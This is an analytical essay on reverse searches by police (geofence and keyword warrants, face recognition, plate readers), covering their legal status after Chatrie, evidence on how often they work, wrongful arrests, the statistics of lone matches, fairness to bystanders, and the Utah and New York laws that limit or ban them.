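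The argument also assumes that the software returns nothing about people who do not match. Justice Souter objected in *Caballes* that the infallible dog is a legal fiction, and he cited evidence that trained dogs are often wrong. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Court nevertheless held that a dog's certification or training can be enough to trust its alert, even if its record in the field is poor. AI search raises a larger problem than occasional mistakes, because a system that always shows its ten best matches will show people even when nobody fits the query. A threshold would prevent this, but only if someone sets it high enough and leaves it alone. *Chatrie* gives the objection about error some support, because the Court said that a search does not become legal by what it turns up. Judges therefore have to assess the filter before anyone runs it, and police cannot defend a loose query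 by pointing to a correct match.

**Repeated querying.** A single query may affect almost no one, but the same database can be searched again and again, so a harm that looks negligible for each query can be large for the system as a whole. Suppose each query returned one resident in a thousand, chosen at random. After 3,000 queries, which is about the average number of Flock searches per agency in EFF's ten months of logs, some 95 per cent of residents would have appeared on at least one list. Real results are not random, and many Flock searches are for a single known plate, so the true share would be different. An officer can also reword a description until someone plausible appears, which a dog's handler cannot easily do.

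*Chatrie* strongly supports this reply. Kagan wrote that the government's power to pick a few hours from an "all-encompassing database" is "more a practical benefit to the government than a limit". She called the result a "virtual panopticon", after the prison designed so that a guard could watch any inmate at any time. Selecting a few matches from a whole population is a very similar benefit. But she was writing about records of phone users' movements, and a court could reasonably say that 75 groups of cameras are not all-encompassing.

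In *Kyllo*, the thermal imager case, the Court said the warrant requirement has no exception for an officer who opens a front door slightly and sees only a rug. This is a good answer to the claim that a match does not matter because it reveals so little. It is a weaker argument for people who do not match, because the officers in *Kyllo* did see the imager's readings of the house. In *Caballes*, the Court also distinguished dog sniffs from thermal imaging, reasoning that an imager can detect lawful activity and a drug dog cannot.

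The distinction between them is less clear for homes. In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), police took a drug dog onto a man's porch, and the Court held that this was a search because they had no permission to bring it there. Kagan wrote separately, for three justices, that it was also a search under *Kyllo*, since police had used a sensitive instrument to detect what was inside a house. On that view, a scan of a home can be a search even if it reveals only contraband. A query that covered doorbell cameras or smart meters might raise the same issue. *Chatrie* relied on *Kyllo* for the point that the amount of information does not matter, so this reply has been stronger since June for records that reach into homes. For plate readers, the rule about public roads is still an obstacle.

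Only the narrowest claim of the scan argument survives. The majority in *Chatrie* tied the search to police obtaining the data, so it probably did not consider people searched if Google only checked their records. That approach is less useful where police already hold the records, because no company hands anything over. A court then has to decide whether the search occurs when the data is recorded or when an officer reads the results. The Baltimore decision chose the officer's access, and Judge Davis asked what Norfolk's images could reveal if an officer queried them.

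Even for Kerr and Bambauer, whether a search is acceptable depends on its filter. A judge can examine a filter defined by a circle on a map and an hour or, with more effort, one defined by a car's make and colour. The open request gives the judge no filter to examine, because the software would work it out while searching. Bambauer also worries that cheap detection could let a government pursue everyone for petty offences, which no filter based on accuracy would prevent.

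## How often does a reverse search point to the right person?

Nobody knows how often a reverse search finds the person who committed the crime. Google published how many geofence warrants it received but not how the investigations ended, and there seems to be no published clearance rate for geofence warrants, keyword warrants or tower dumps. In June the Supreme Court said there is "some uncertainty about how often the technique in fact works". The evidence comes from a few people who handled the warrants, from journalists who collected some of them, and from police and their lawyers, who naturally describe the cases that went well.

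### Which crimes the warrants solved

The Court took its remark from Kerr (2026), *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, where Kerr wrote that geofencing "may have been mostly a dud". He had found surprisingly few prosecutions that seemed to involve geofence evidence, and he attributed this to most offenders not having turned on Location History. Richard Salgado, who helped create Google's geofence policy, told him by email that the warrants were little more than "investigative lottery tickets". Salgado said that police abandoned many of them before the third step, when Google supplies names, and that successes were rare.

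Kerr warned that none of this was in the court record. The known prosecutions probably understate the successes, because courts usually sealed the warrants and defendants who pleaded guilty may never have learned that police used one. A low success rate also suited Kerr's argument that Location History had not increased police power enough for *Carpenter* to apply. Salgado's account is harder to discount, because he oversaw Google's responses for years. But Google could see only how far a warrant got, and presumably rarely learned whether an arrest followed.

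One of the largest reviews of actual warrants is Love and Alba's 2023 Bloomberg Businessweek investigation, *Google User Data Has Become a Favorite Police Shortcut*, which examined 115 warrants for location and search data from Austin, Denver, Phoenix, Raleigh and San Francisco. It found numerous warrants that produced nothing useful, but gave no overall rate. In Surprise, a suburb of Phoenix, a detective obtained five geofence warrants in under three months over burglaries and vandalism at building sites, and no prosecutions followed. One of them, over the theft of a wood chipper, covered almost a week. Police in Raleigh used both a geofence warrant and a keyword warrant to look for a stolen police radio, and found neither the radio nor the thief. Google said it supplied some information in about 80 per cent of cases, but that figure appears to cover search warrants of every kind, and it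 doesn't measure how often the information helped solve a crime.

The reporters also found successes. Travis Staab, a detective in Mesa, Arizona, used a geofence warrant to investigate an old gun shop burglary, and Google's data showed one device active in the shopping centre long after closing time. His partner identified a thief whose phone had been beside a power box when the electricity in the car park went off. Staab compared the data to "an electronic fingerprint", but he had not had much luck with the warrants in his own cases since the first.

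The Local Government Legal Center (2026), a coalition of groups representing counties and cities, told the Supreme Court that police would never have solved four deaths without geofence warrants. In Cobb County, Georgia, a fatal stabbing had gone unsolved for months when a warrant led police to the phone of Dunte Holmes, whose DNA matched blood at the scene. In Paramount, California, investigators requested data on six places a murdered man had visited on the morning of his death, and found devices that had been at several of them. The other two cases were a hit-and-run in rural California and a murder in Michigan, where local police had obtained the geofence data but failed to follow it up.

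These cases are good evidence that geofence warrants can solve serious crimes when other methods have failed. They provide little evidence of how often this happens, because lawyers chose them to persuade a court, and Google received more than 20,000 geofence warrants between 2018 and 2020 alone. The brief also argued that location data is more reliable than an eyewitness. That may be true for locating a phone, but police still have to work out who was carrying it and what that person was doing.

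Some warrants failed for practical reasons. A 2021 note in the *Harvard Law Review* reported that Google could take as long as six months to answer, when the data was often useless. Some offenders also leave their phones at home. In the Denver arson case, police obtained almost two dozen warrants, including two geofence orders, without finding a lead. The keyword warrant then led them to Gavin Seymour, who had looked up the address 14 times. It also returned someone with no connection to the fire, and detectives ruled her out only after going through her search and location history.

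In 2024 Flock, which makes licence-plate readers, said that its technology helped solve about 10 per cent of reported crime in the United States. Its own employees carried out the study, and the figure does not separate searches for a known plate from searches by description, so it is of little help in judging how often a reverse search points to the right person.

### How innocent people became suspects

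In 2018 police in Arizona arrested Jorge Molina for murder based on a geofence warrant and told him that his phone "without a doubt" put him at the scene. Several witnesses confirmed he had been elsewhere, according to the *Harvard Law Review* note, and the same data had repeatedly shown him in more than one place at once. He spent six days in jail while police told dozens of news outlets that he was the suspect. He lost his job and his car and dropped out of school.

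Love and Alba report that Molina had lent his car and an old phone to an acquaintance, whom police later arrested for the murder. Google's records tracked devices linked to Molina's account, but the police treated them as a record of where Molina himself had been. They should have suspected the mistake from the impossible readings, since an account that appears in two places at once is probably in use on two devices.

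Zachary McCoy's records, by contrast, accurately showed where he had been. The Markup (2020) reported that he tracked his bicycle rides around his neighbourhood in Gainesville, Florida, with Runkeeper, a fitness app that used Google's location services. His rides put him near a burglary, and police obtained a geofence warrant. In January 2020 Google told him that it might release his data unless he went to court within seven days. He spent several thousand dollars on a lawyer and blocked the release. The lawyer, Caleb Kenyon, said that nothing connected McCoy with the burglary except Google's record of him on the street. The search worked as designed, but being on the street was very weak evidence of burglary.

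Most mistaken leads probably end more quietly. Police in Chandler, Arizona, questioned a salesman named Roy Schahrer after Google's data put him near a shooting in 2021, and ruled him out after establishing that he regularly fed cats in the area. He told the Bloomberg reporters that he did not mind.

**Face searches.** More wrongful arrests have come to light after face searches than after geofence warrants. In June 2026, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reported over a dozen after face searches in recent years. The article covered a lawsuit by a man named Dillon, whom police in Jacksonville Beach arrested in 2023 because they believed he had tried to entice a child out of a fast-food restaurant. They relied mainly on a software match between his photograph and a picture of the suspect. Dillon told them he had been more than 300 miles away,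 and he later cleared his name.

Reporters have since described more cases. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a 38-year-old man in Jacksonville who lost $45,000 and, for a time, contact with his daughter because of his arrest. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) describes a woman who spent six months in jail. She alleges in her complaint that police in North Dakota treated a face search result as probable cause and had no other evidence.

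The count is a minimum, because it includes only people who sued or whose story reached a reporter. It also doesn't give an error rate, because nobody publishes how many arrests follow face searches. A dozen mistaken arrests would be alarming out of a few hundred, but might compare well with eyewitness identifications if there were a hundred thousand.

**Licence plates.** No comparable count seems to exist for plate readers. Their best-known errors came from checks against lists of wanted vehicles, which are not reverse searches. In San Francisco in 2009, officers held Denise Green at gunpoint because a reader had misread one digit of her plate. In Aurora, Colorado, in 2020, police ordered Brittney Gilliam and several children out of their car and onto the ground because the car's plate number matched that of a stolen motorcycle registered in another state.

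A 2025 case from Colorado is closer to a reverse search. A police sergeant accused Chrisanna Elser of stealing a parcel from a doorstep, partly because cameras had recorded her vehicle in the town around the time of the theft. She gathered her own footage and location records, and the police dropped the charge. Like McCoy, she had been nearby for an ordinary reason.

### What a single match is worth

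Suppose police search a database of N people for something they know about the culprit. Each innocent person has a chance f of matching by coincidence. The culprit has a chance c of being in the database, and we assume he is certain to match if he is in it. The search returns exactly one person.

This can happen in two ways. Either the culprit is in the database and nobody else matches, which has probability c × (1 − f)^(N − 1), or the culprit is missing and exactly one of the N innocent people matches, which has probability (1 − c) × Nf × (1 − f)^(N − 1). The last factor is the same in both, so it cancels. The chance that the match is the culprit is therefore

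c / (c + (1 − c)Nf)

Nf is the expected number of innocent people who match. The table gives the result for three values of Nf.

| Chance that the culprit is recorded (c) | Nf = 0.01 | Nf = 0.1 | Nf = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 53% | 10% |
| 1 in 3 | 98% | 83% | 33% |
| 2 in 3 | 99.5% | 95% | 67% |

If c is one-third, roughly the share of active Google users who had Location History switched on, a lone match is the culprit 98 per cent of the time when the expected number of innocent matches is 0.01, and 33 per cent of the time when it is 1. In the column for one expected innocent match, the answer always equals c, so the police could have guessed it before searching. The value of c in Midlothian is uncertain. Kerr pointed out that the one-third figure might be domestic or global and might count accounts rather than phones in use. A robber can also leave his phone behind.

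By the same reasoning, when f is small and m people match, the chance that the culprit is one of them is cm / (cm + (1 − c)Nf). Midlothian's first list had 19 people on it. If about 18 innocent users would have been inside the circle during an ordinary hour (Nf ≈ 18) and c is one-third, the list had about a 35 per cent chance of including the robber, and each person on it had about a 2 per cent chance of being the robber.

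The case for investigating Chatrie was that his phone arrived about ten minutes before the robbery and left straight after it. If one innocent visitor in 20 would show a similar path, Nf falls from 18 to 0.9, and a lone match is right about 36 per cent of the time. If only one in a thousand would, it is right about 97 per cent of the time. Nobody has measured the actual proportion. Detective Hylton asked for three names, so he evidently did not think the location data singled out one person.

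This also explains why the successful searches worked. Few innocent phones are in a closed shopping centre at night, and very few turn up at several of the places a murder victim visited in one morning. Adding a condition that the culprit meets but most other people do not makes Nf much smaller, as the FBI's two-tower condition in Mississippi would have done.

The formula assumes that innocent people match independently and with equal probability, but someone who lives beside the credit union is far more likely to be in the fence than someone across the county, and brothers resemble each other. It also assumes that the culprit always matches, but a blurred photograph or a poor location estimate can prevent this. If he matches only half the time, c has to be halved. The formula also assumes that police ran only one search, so it overstates the strength of a lone match that appears only after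 they reword the query several times.

Within these limits, a larger database makes a lone match weaker evidence, because more innocent people could match. Suppose a face search has a one in a million chance of wrongly matching any given person, and there is a one-third chance that the culprit's photograph is in the file. If the file holds 100,000 photographs, a lone match is right 83 per cent of the time. If it holds a million and c is still one-third, a lone match is right 33 per cent of the time. But police usually add photographs in the hope of including the culprit, and adding them raises c as well. Statisticians have argued for decades about how to weigh these two effects in DNA cases.

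### The dispute over DNA database matches

In 1972 someone killed Diana Sylvester, a nurse in San Francisco. Three decades later, police compared a degraded DNA sample from the case with about 338,000 profiles in California's offender database and found one match, John Puckett. The sample gave only a partial profile that about one in 1.1 million unrelated people would share. The jury in *People v. Puckett* heard that figure and convicted him in 2008.

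Puckett's lawyers wanted to tell the jury that the search had a nearly one in three chance of picking out an innocent person. They relied on a 1996 recommendation by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to multiply the match probability by the size of the database when a search has produced the suspect. Multiplying 1 in 1.1 million by 338,000 gives about 0.31. The judge did not allow this argument. Later in 2008, the California Supreme Court held in *People v. Nelson* that prosecutors may give juries the unmultiplied figure in such cases.

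The product is Nf in the formula above, the number of coincidental matches to expect if nobody in the database is the culprit. The chance of at least one such match is about 26 per cent. The chance that Puckett was innocent also depends on c, though the product is easily misread as a one-in-three chance of his innocence. If the killer had a one-third chance of being in the database, a lone match would point to him about 62 per cent of the time, and if he had a two-thirds chance, about 87 per cent.

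The statisticians David Balding and Peter Donnelly argued in 1996 that multiplying is a mistake, because a database search gives police more information than testing one suspect does. It shows both that one person matches and that everyone else in the database does not. If a database held everybody who could have committed the crime and only one person matched, that person would have to be the culprit, assuming no laboratory error. Yet under the multiplication rule, the match would count as weaker evidence than the same match in a smaller database.

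Suppose that three million men could have killed Sylvester and that, before any DNA testing, each was equally likely to have done it. If the police had picked Puckett at random, tested only him and found a match, the chance that he was the source would be about 27 per cent. If they had found him by searching 338,000 of those men, and none of the others matched, it would be about 29 per cent, so the search makes the case against him slightly stronger.

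This agrees with the formula. If the database is a random sample of M possible culprits, then c equals N/M, and the formula reduces to 1 / (1 + (M − N)f), which rises as N grows. The National Research Council's rule measures how easily a search could produce a false lead. A jury has to decide whether this particular lead is false, and Balding and Donnelly's calculation addresses that question. But their calculation requires an estimate of how many other people could have committed the crime, and a court may be reluctant to ask jurors for one.

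For other kinds of reverse search, the effect of a larger database depends on who the new records describe. A state that adds its driving-licence photographs to a file of arrest photographs makes it much more likely that a local robber is in the file. A company that scrapes pictures from all over the world also adds many strangers thousands of miles away who look like him, which raises Nf much more than c. Police can discount these distant faces if they check where the people were. By contrast, adding a user in Brazil to Google's database made no practical difference to a search around a credit union in Virginia, because that user had almost no chance of matching.

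DNA evidence also has the advantage that laboratories can estimate f from samples of the population. Nobody has published such a figure for a suspicious path through a car park or for "man in an orange vest". When software always returns its ten best matches, f is undefined until someone sets a threshold.

### What independent evidence adds

A weak match can still be a useful starting point for an investigation. If one innocent match is expected and c is one-third, the odds are two to one against the person on the list being guilty. If police then find evidence that is a thousand times more likely to turn up if he is guilty than if he is innocent, the odds become 500 to one in favour of guilt, a probability of about 99.8 per cent.

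In Chatrie's case, the Supreme Court mentioned only "further police work" between police obtaining the names and the charges. Press reports say that police searched his home with a warrant and found a gun and nearly $100,000 in cash, including notes in bands signed by the credit union's teller. Clee (2026), writing for the police website Law Officer, also says that investigators recovered roughly half the stolen money. An innocent person would almost never have the stolen cash at home, so by then it hardly mattered whether the geofence had put the probability that he was the robber at 36 or 97 per cent. He pleaded guilty to armed robbery and to brandishing a firearm, but kept the right to appeal over the search.

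Evidence adds this much only if it is independent of the match. Chatrie's presence near the credit union could not confirm the search, because the search had selected him for being there. Prosecutors also relied on Puckett's convictions for sexual assault, but he was in the offender database because he had a criminal record, so the convictions set him apart less there than they would have in the general population.

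Eyewitnesses raise the same problem after a face search. The software picks out people who look like the culprit, so a witness who sees one of them in a set of photographs has a good chance of choosing him even if he is innocent. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in January 2020, was among the first people publicly known to have been wrongly arrested after such a search. A security contractor who had not seen the theft in person picked out his photograph after watching the surveillance video that police had used for the search. Because the identification relied on the same video, it added little to the evidence from the search.

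McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, traces the wrongful arrests in Jacksonville to officers who treated candidates as probable cause instead of as leads. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, ruled in November that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The case concerns Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque.

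The ruling allows Osorio's lawsuit to go ahead but does not establish that the detective did what Osorio alleges. In several of these cases, however good the software was, the police could have looked for evidence that the match was wrong by making a few telephone calls. Osorio had not been at the bank, Dillon said he was hundreds of miles away, and Molina had witnesses. According to Osorio's complaint, his local department's policy was already to treat a face match as only a lead.

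## Is it fair to search everyone in order to find one person?

A reverse search that leads to the right person still gives the police information about people who did nothing. In Midlothian, officers saw location data from 18 users besides Chatrie, followed the movements of eight of them for two hours and learned the names of two. A court could eventually uphold that warrant without settling whether the police treated those people fairly.

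### A reason that concerns the person searched

The most common moral objection is that the state owes people a reason specific to them before it investigates them. Friedman and Stein (2016) wrote that the government must always be able to say why it has singled out a particular person or group. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2026) and three other groups told the Supreme Court that police use reverse searches to develop a suspicion, when they should have one before they gather any information.

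The order matters partly because it gives people some control. If police investigate only those whose conduct gives them grounds, most people can avoid investigation by obeying the law, but nobody can plan to stay away from the scene of a robbery that has not happened yet. A reverse search can also leave innocent people having to explain themselves. In a brief quoted in Reason's *Controversial Geofence Warrants Face Supreme Court Challenge* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the ACLU and others said that geofence searches "turn innocent bystanders into suspects". Detective Hylton asked for names more than seven weeks after the robbery, and by then few people could prove why they had been on a particular street one Monday afternoon.

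Stated this strictly, though, the principle would rule out a lot of ordinary police work. Courts summon witnesses whom nobody suspects, and officers knock on every door in a street after a murder. In *Illinois v. Lidster* (2004), police in a Chicago suburb were looking for the driver who had killed a cyclist. They stopped every car at the same place and time of night about a week later to ask whether anyone had seen the accident. The Supreme Court upheld the checkpoint. The police had a reason that concerned those drivers, who might use the road regularly and have seen something. Having been near a crime is a reason of the same kind. It seems enough to justify a question, but it is a weak reason to look at where someone went next. The drivers in *Lidster* also knew that the police had stopped them and could decline to help, while the phone users in Midlothian had no such choice.

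A more defensible principle is that a heavier burden needs a better reason. Slobogin defends geofencing on this basis. He would treat all three steps as searches, but he thinks two hours of location data reveals far less than a search of a house or a person. He would therefore require police at steps two and three only to give a judge plausible reasons, a standard he compares to the rule that lets officers briefly stop and frisk someone on less than probable cause. His argument is persuasive for a user who drove past the credit union on the way home, but less so for someone who spent those two hours at a clinic, and police cannot know which they will find until they look.

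A short list can also be worse for the people on it than a long one. *Closed Universe Searches*, an article in the *California Law Review*, gives the example of a disabled woman who is sexually assaulted in a group home. Only six people had access to her room, and police want DNA from all of them. If nothing else distinguishes the six, each has a one in six chance of being guilty, which is much higher than a passer-by's but too low for police to act on in an ordinary investigation. The article warns that a court that would never order DNA samples from every man in a neighbourhood might order them from three men. Narrowing a search spares the people it excludes, but makes it easier to justify a more intrusive search of the rest.

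### What happens when officers choose the suspects

Defenders of reverse searches reply that individual suspicion has often been a poor safeguard. Bambauer (2024), in *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment*, points out that officers build suspicion from tips, hunches and a neighbourhood's reputation, and that this harms innocent people from minorities. Her examples include New York's stop-and-frisk programme. The city's police made about 4.4 million stops between January 2004 and June 2012, and the law required some suspicion of each person stopped. More than 80 per cent of the stops were of Black or Hispanic people, and 88 per cent led to neither an arrest nor a summons. By contrast, a query for every phone within 150 metres of a credit union selects phones by location, regardless of what their owners look like.

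An older case shows the harm police can do without a reverse search. In 1965, police in Meridian, Mississippi, were looking for a rapist whom the victim could describe only as a young Black man. They took at least 24 Black youths to the station, fingerprinted them and let them go. The Supreme Court overturned the resulting conviction in *Davis v. Mississippi* (1969). If the police had already held everyone's fingerprints, they could have found the match without bringing in any of the others. Critics of reverse searches would answer that they fear exactly this kind of file.

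Bambauer also uses the Midlothian case to argue that the two people police investigated before the geofence, including the ex-boyfriend, probably suffered more than the 18 innocent users. She says police did not identify or question any of the 18. She is wrong that none were identified, since the Supreme Court recorded that Google identified three users. Her comparison still has force, because police questioned the ex-boyfriend on a tip that was about him but false. However, he knew that police suspected him and could answer them, while someone on Google's list could do so only if police got in touch.

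Bambauer had already made the argument about discretion in 2022, in *Geofence Warrants Are the Future (and That's a Good Thing)*. The argument applies best to the first step of a geofence search. Once officers have the list, they choose whom to follow and whom to name, as Hylton did. They also decide which crimes deserve a warrant. Bambauer accepts much of this. She says geofence searches as police have used them do not meet her definition of a filtered dragnet, because police see data about innocent people. She would call even a true filtered dragnet reasonable only if police use it evenhandedly. The argument is weaker still for searches by description, because an officer who types in someone's race and clothing brings personal judgment into the query.

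### Does spreading a small burden make it fairer?

Justice Robert Jackson gave the classic argument for equal burdens in *Railway Express Agency v. New York* (1949). He thought the best practical protection against arbitrary government was to make officials impose on everybody whatever they wanted to impose on a few. Officials can ignore complaints about a bad rule that affects only a minority, but if it affects everyone, voters will get rid of it. Everyone queues for airport screening, for example, including politicians and their families, and most people would think it less fair if guards searched only passengers whose looks they disliked.

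This argument works only if the burden falls on people fairly evenly and they know about it. Google's scan of its Location History database was even, because it covered every user. But people lose least at that stage, and some would say they lose nothing. The real burden starts with the list of matches, and some people are much more likely to appear on these lists than others.

Suppose two districts each cover two square miles, and police obtain 20 geofence warrants a year in one and two a year in the other. Each warrant covers a randomly placed area the size of the Midlothian fence. Someone who is at home whenever a crime happens has about a one in 73 chance of being inside any given fence. Over ten years, their chance of appearing on at least one list is about 94 per cent in the first district and 24 per cent in the second. Real crimes cluster, so people who live above a shop that thieves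 often rob, or who work nights in a petrol station, could appear on many lists while others appear on none.

However, people in the first district are also robbed more often and have the most to gain if the police catch the robbers. Bambauer stresses that police solve even fewer crimes in Black neighbourhoods than elsewhere, and she quotes the legal scholar William Stuntz's view that these places get too little of the policing that does the most good. If geofence warrants solved a lot of crime in the district that bore most of the searches, the uneven burden might be fair. But nobody has published figures that would show this, and police do not ask the residents whether they accept the trade-off.

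The other condition, that people know about the burden, was mostly unmet. Few users knew that Google answered these warrants, so voters could hardly object to the burden. The company published no count of the warrants until five years after the first one.

Moral philosophers disagree about whether small burdens on many people add up to something serious. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argues that we should test a principle by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject it, comparing individual complaints without adding them together. On this test, the number of people inside a geofence matters less than the burden on each of them. The family of a murder victim has a stronger complaint against police who ignore useful data than a passer-by has against police who see an hour of anonymous location points.

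However, under the same test we must look at the person on the list with the strongest complaint, whose burden may be far above the average. Most of the 3,000 people the Albuquerque warrant would have reached would have lost very little, but a few may have been somewhere they had told nobody about. "A small burden spread over many people" is therefore often misleading, because most people bear almost nothing while a few may bear a lot, and the police find out which only after they have the data.

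Spreading the burden makes a search fairer in one respect, because it shows that the police did not single anyone out. That answers the complaint about prejudice, but someone can still object that the police had too little reason to look at where they went, even if the police looked at 18 other people too.

### Rallies, churches and reporters

In 2020, investigators used geofence warrants after protests in at least three American cities. Minneapolis police used one to identify phones near a car-parts shop that had burned two days after an officer murdered George Floyd. Google told one man that the warrant covered his account, and he said he had gone there only to film. In Kenosha, Wisconsin, where people were protesting the police shooting of Jacob Blake, federal agents obtained a warrant to investigate a fire at a library. In Seattle, the FBI used Google location data to investigate an arson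 attack on the police union's building after a Black Lives Matter protest.

Investigators who sought warrants like these were targeting fires, and many of the people nearby were protesters. The Center for Democracy and Technology describes the warrants as targeting protests, which is less accurate. The distinction matters when judging the officers' motives, but it makes little difference to a peaceful protester, because the police learn about the protester's attendance either way.

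The law has long treated membership in a group as sensitive information. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court refused to let Alabama force the NAACP to hand over its list of members, some of whom had lost jobs or faced threats when their names became known. Police who put a geofence around a meeting can get a similar list without asking the organisation.

What the query selects for therefore matters a great deal. The fence in Midlothian included a church, but the police drew it around the scene of a robbery. The Center for Democracy and Technology imagines a different search, in which police investigating a pastor for tax fraud demand the names of everyone who watched one of his sermons on YouTube. Watching the sermon is no evidence of tax fraud, so the people on the list would share only an interest in his preaching. The group also cites a 2023 lawsuit in which a Californian church,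 Calvary Chapel San Jose, alleges that Santa Clara County monitored its premises without a warrant during the pandemic, using commercial location data. If that is true, the county was studying attendance at worship.

The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which filed briefs at every stage of Chatrie's appeal, argues that location dragnets let the government find out who met a reporter. After the Supreme Court ruled in *Zurcher* that police could search a student newspaper, Congress restricted searches for journalists' notes and other materials. But an investigator looking for the source of a leak might need only a list of the phones in a café at the time of a meeting, and the reporter would probably never find out. Judge Wynn cited the committee's brief in his 2024 dissent.

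### Do people behave differently if they know?

The Center for Democracy and Technology predicts that some people will stay away from religious services and rallies for fear that police might later obtain their location. This is plausible, but the group supports it with legal precedents, not measurements of behaviour. The best-known research concerns a different kind of surveillance, the National Security Agency's internet monitoring. Newspapers began to publish Edward Snowden's disclosures about it in June 2013, which let researchers compare behaviour before and after that date.

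Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) covers 32 months of traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects linked to terrorism, such as car bombs and the Taliban. Their combined views fell by more than a quarter, from about three million a month just before the disclosures to about 2.2 million two months later. Part of the fall may have had another cause, since the Boston Marathon bombing that April had probably sent many readers to those pages. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015) uses Google's data on the popularity of 282 search terms in 11 countries. Searches fell for terms that people had rated as likely to get them into trouble with the American government, but only by a few per cent.

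These studies make it likely that some people avoid lawful reading when they think the government is watching. They do not measure whether anyone skips a protest or a religious service, which people may be less willing to give up than an encyclopaedia article because it may matter more to them. Geofence warrants also could not have discouraged many people while hardly anyone had heard of them. This is a problem for the equal-burden argument, because voters can control a practice only if they know about it, and knowing about it may discourage some of them from attending a protest or service.

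### What victims can ask for

Victims have a claim to fair treatment too. Bambauer cites estimates that about 25 million Americans, or 8 per cent of the population, suffer a violent felony or a felony-level theft each year. Police clear about 42 per cent of the violent crimes reported to them and under 15 per cent of the property crimes. She adds that location data can sometimes replace testimony from witnesses who would risk retaliation. Victims can also appear on the lists. The teller whom the robber threatened in Midlothian would have been one of the 19 if she used Location History.

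Victims can reasonably expect the police to make a serious effort, but not to use every possible method. Nobody thinks a burglary victim has a right to have every house in the street searched. The seriousness of the crime therefore affects how much police can fairly ask of bystanders. Most people would probably accept that an officer might see an hour of their movements if it helped to find a murderer. They might feel differently about the Arizona warrant that covered nearly a week to investigate the theft of a wood chipper. Bambauer, whose examples tend to be serious crimes, would allow an arrest after a filtered dragnet only for conduct bad enough to deserve prison.

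A serious crime can justify asking more people for a little information. But it does not make any particular bystander more likely to have committed it, so it does not by itself justify looking further into the life of someone about whom the police know only that they were nearby. It also does little to justify a query that selects people by belief. If someone throws a petrol bomb at a political group's rally, police have a strong case for identifying the phones within a few metres of the spot at that moment. They would have a much weaker case for listing everyone who attended the group's last five meetings, even if the bomb had killed someone.

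Bambauer concludes from Midlothian that police should use geofences as a first resort, because they would find the right person sooner and bother fewer innocent people. If Hylton had started with the geofence, he might never have questioned the ex-boyfriend. But Midlothian was only one investigation. If police searched this way after every robbery, burglary and theft, there would be far more lists, and people who live or work where those crimes happen would appear on them repeatedly. Even if it is fair to impose this burden on a bystander once, to solve a murder, it may not be fair to impose it every month.

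## What other limits exist or have been proposed?

A warrant's description of its target limits only searches that need a warrant. It does not settle which crimes justify a reverse search, what happens to the records of uninvolved people, or how often police may search the same streets. Legislatures, foreign courts and companies have tried to address these problems in other ways.

### Utah's rules

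Corbly (2023) wrote in a March opinion piece for the *Salt Lake Tribune* that several states had bills on reverse searches but none had enacted one. The Utah Legislature enacted one that year. Its *Law Enforcement Investigation Amendments* (2023) require a warrant for geofence data and tower dumps. The application must include a map of the geofence, or the distance from the crime scene to each cell tower. It must also open with a notice to the judge that some of the devices may belong to people who had no part in the crime.

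The company must anonymise the first list. If police want more data on particular devices, they need another warrant that identifies those devices. To get a name, they must show probable cause to believe that the device "was used or otherwise implicated in a crime". Under these rules, Detective Hylton would have had to go back to the magistrate instead of emailing Google, which addresses most of Justice Jackson's objection to the Midlothian warrant.

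The law restricts the first list much less. Police need probable cause to believe that evidence will be found within the fence, which is close to the government's test in *Chatrie*. The law sets no maximum area, period or number of people. A warrant as broad as the Albuquerque one could meet its terms.

The list of eligible crimes is also long, covering every felony and many misdemeanours, including poaching and minor offences that form part of a pattern. Techdirt's *Utah Cops Used ‘Reverse Warrants’* describes Utah police using such warrants to find petty criminals, and this list would not always stop them. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Investigation Amendments* (2025) added keyword searches with a shorter list, mainly felonies against people and the two most serious grades of felony for crimes such as burglary, robbery and property destruction.

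Utah also controls what happens to the data. Police may not use location records from a reverse search in another investigation, or link them to other location data unless they obtained both to investigate the same incident. They must destroy unrelated records once the case ends. Each agency must report every year how many of these location warrants it requested, how many the courts granted, and how many devices each one returned, a count that Google's published figures lack. An agency that does not report loses its state grants.

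Utah's law forbids police to "obtain" the data without a warrant, so as written it covers buying data as well as demanding it. But it binds only the state's own and local agencies, not the FBI. It covers electronic devices and search terms, but not faces, number plates or descriptions of people on video. Courts would have to decide whether typing a prompt into a chatbot counts as electronically searching for a phrase. If police break the law, courts apply the same rules for excluding evidence as for a Fourth Amendment violation, presumably including the good-faith exception.

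### Bills to ban the searches

The New York State Assembly's *Reverse location and reverse keyword search prohibition act* (2025) would forbid courts from issuing geofence, tower dump or keyword warrants. It would also bar state and local agencies from making voluntary requests or asking a federal agency to run the search for them. Courts would have to exclude the evidence even if police would have found it by other means. That would change the result in a case like *Bryant*, where a New Jersey court admitted tower dump evidence because police would have found it anyway.

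Under the bill, people whose records police obtained could sue for at least $1,000 per violation. If all 19 users in Midlothian had sued under such a law, damages would have totaled at least $19,000, and in Albuquerque they could have exceeded $3 million. However, the bill does not require anyone to tell people about the search, so few would know that they could sue.

A ban is the only limit that fully answers the objection that police should have a reason specific to each person before they look at that person's records. It would also have prevented the warrant that led police to a suspect in the Cobb County stabbing, and New York's bill has no exception for emergencies. Corbly thought bans failed to balance privacy with public safety and preferred Utah's approach. A ban also covers only the searches its drafters had in mind. New York's bill defines the banned searches by devices and search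 terms, so an officer could still search a camera network for a man in an orange vest.

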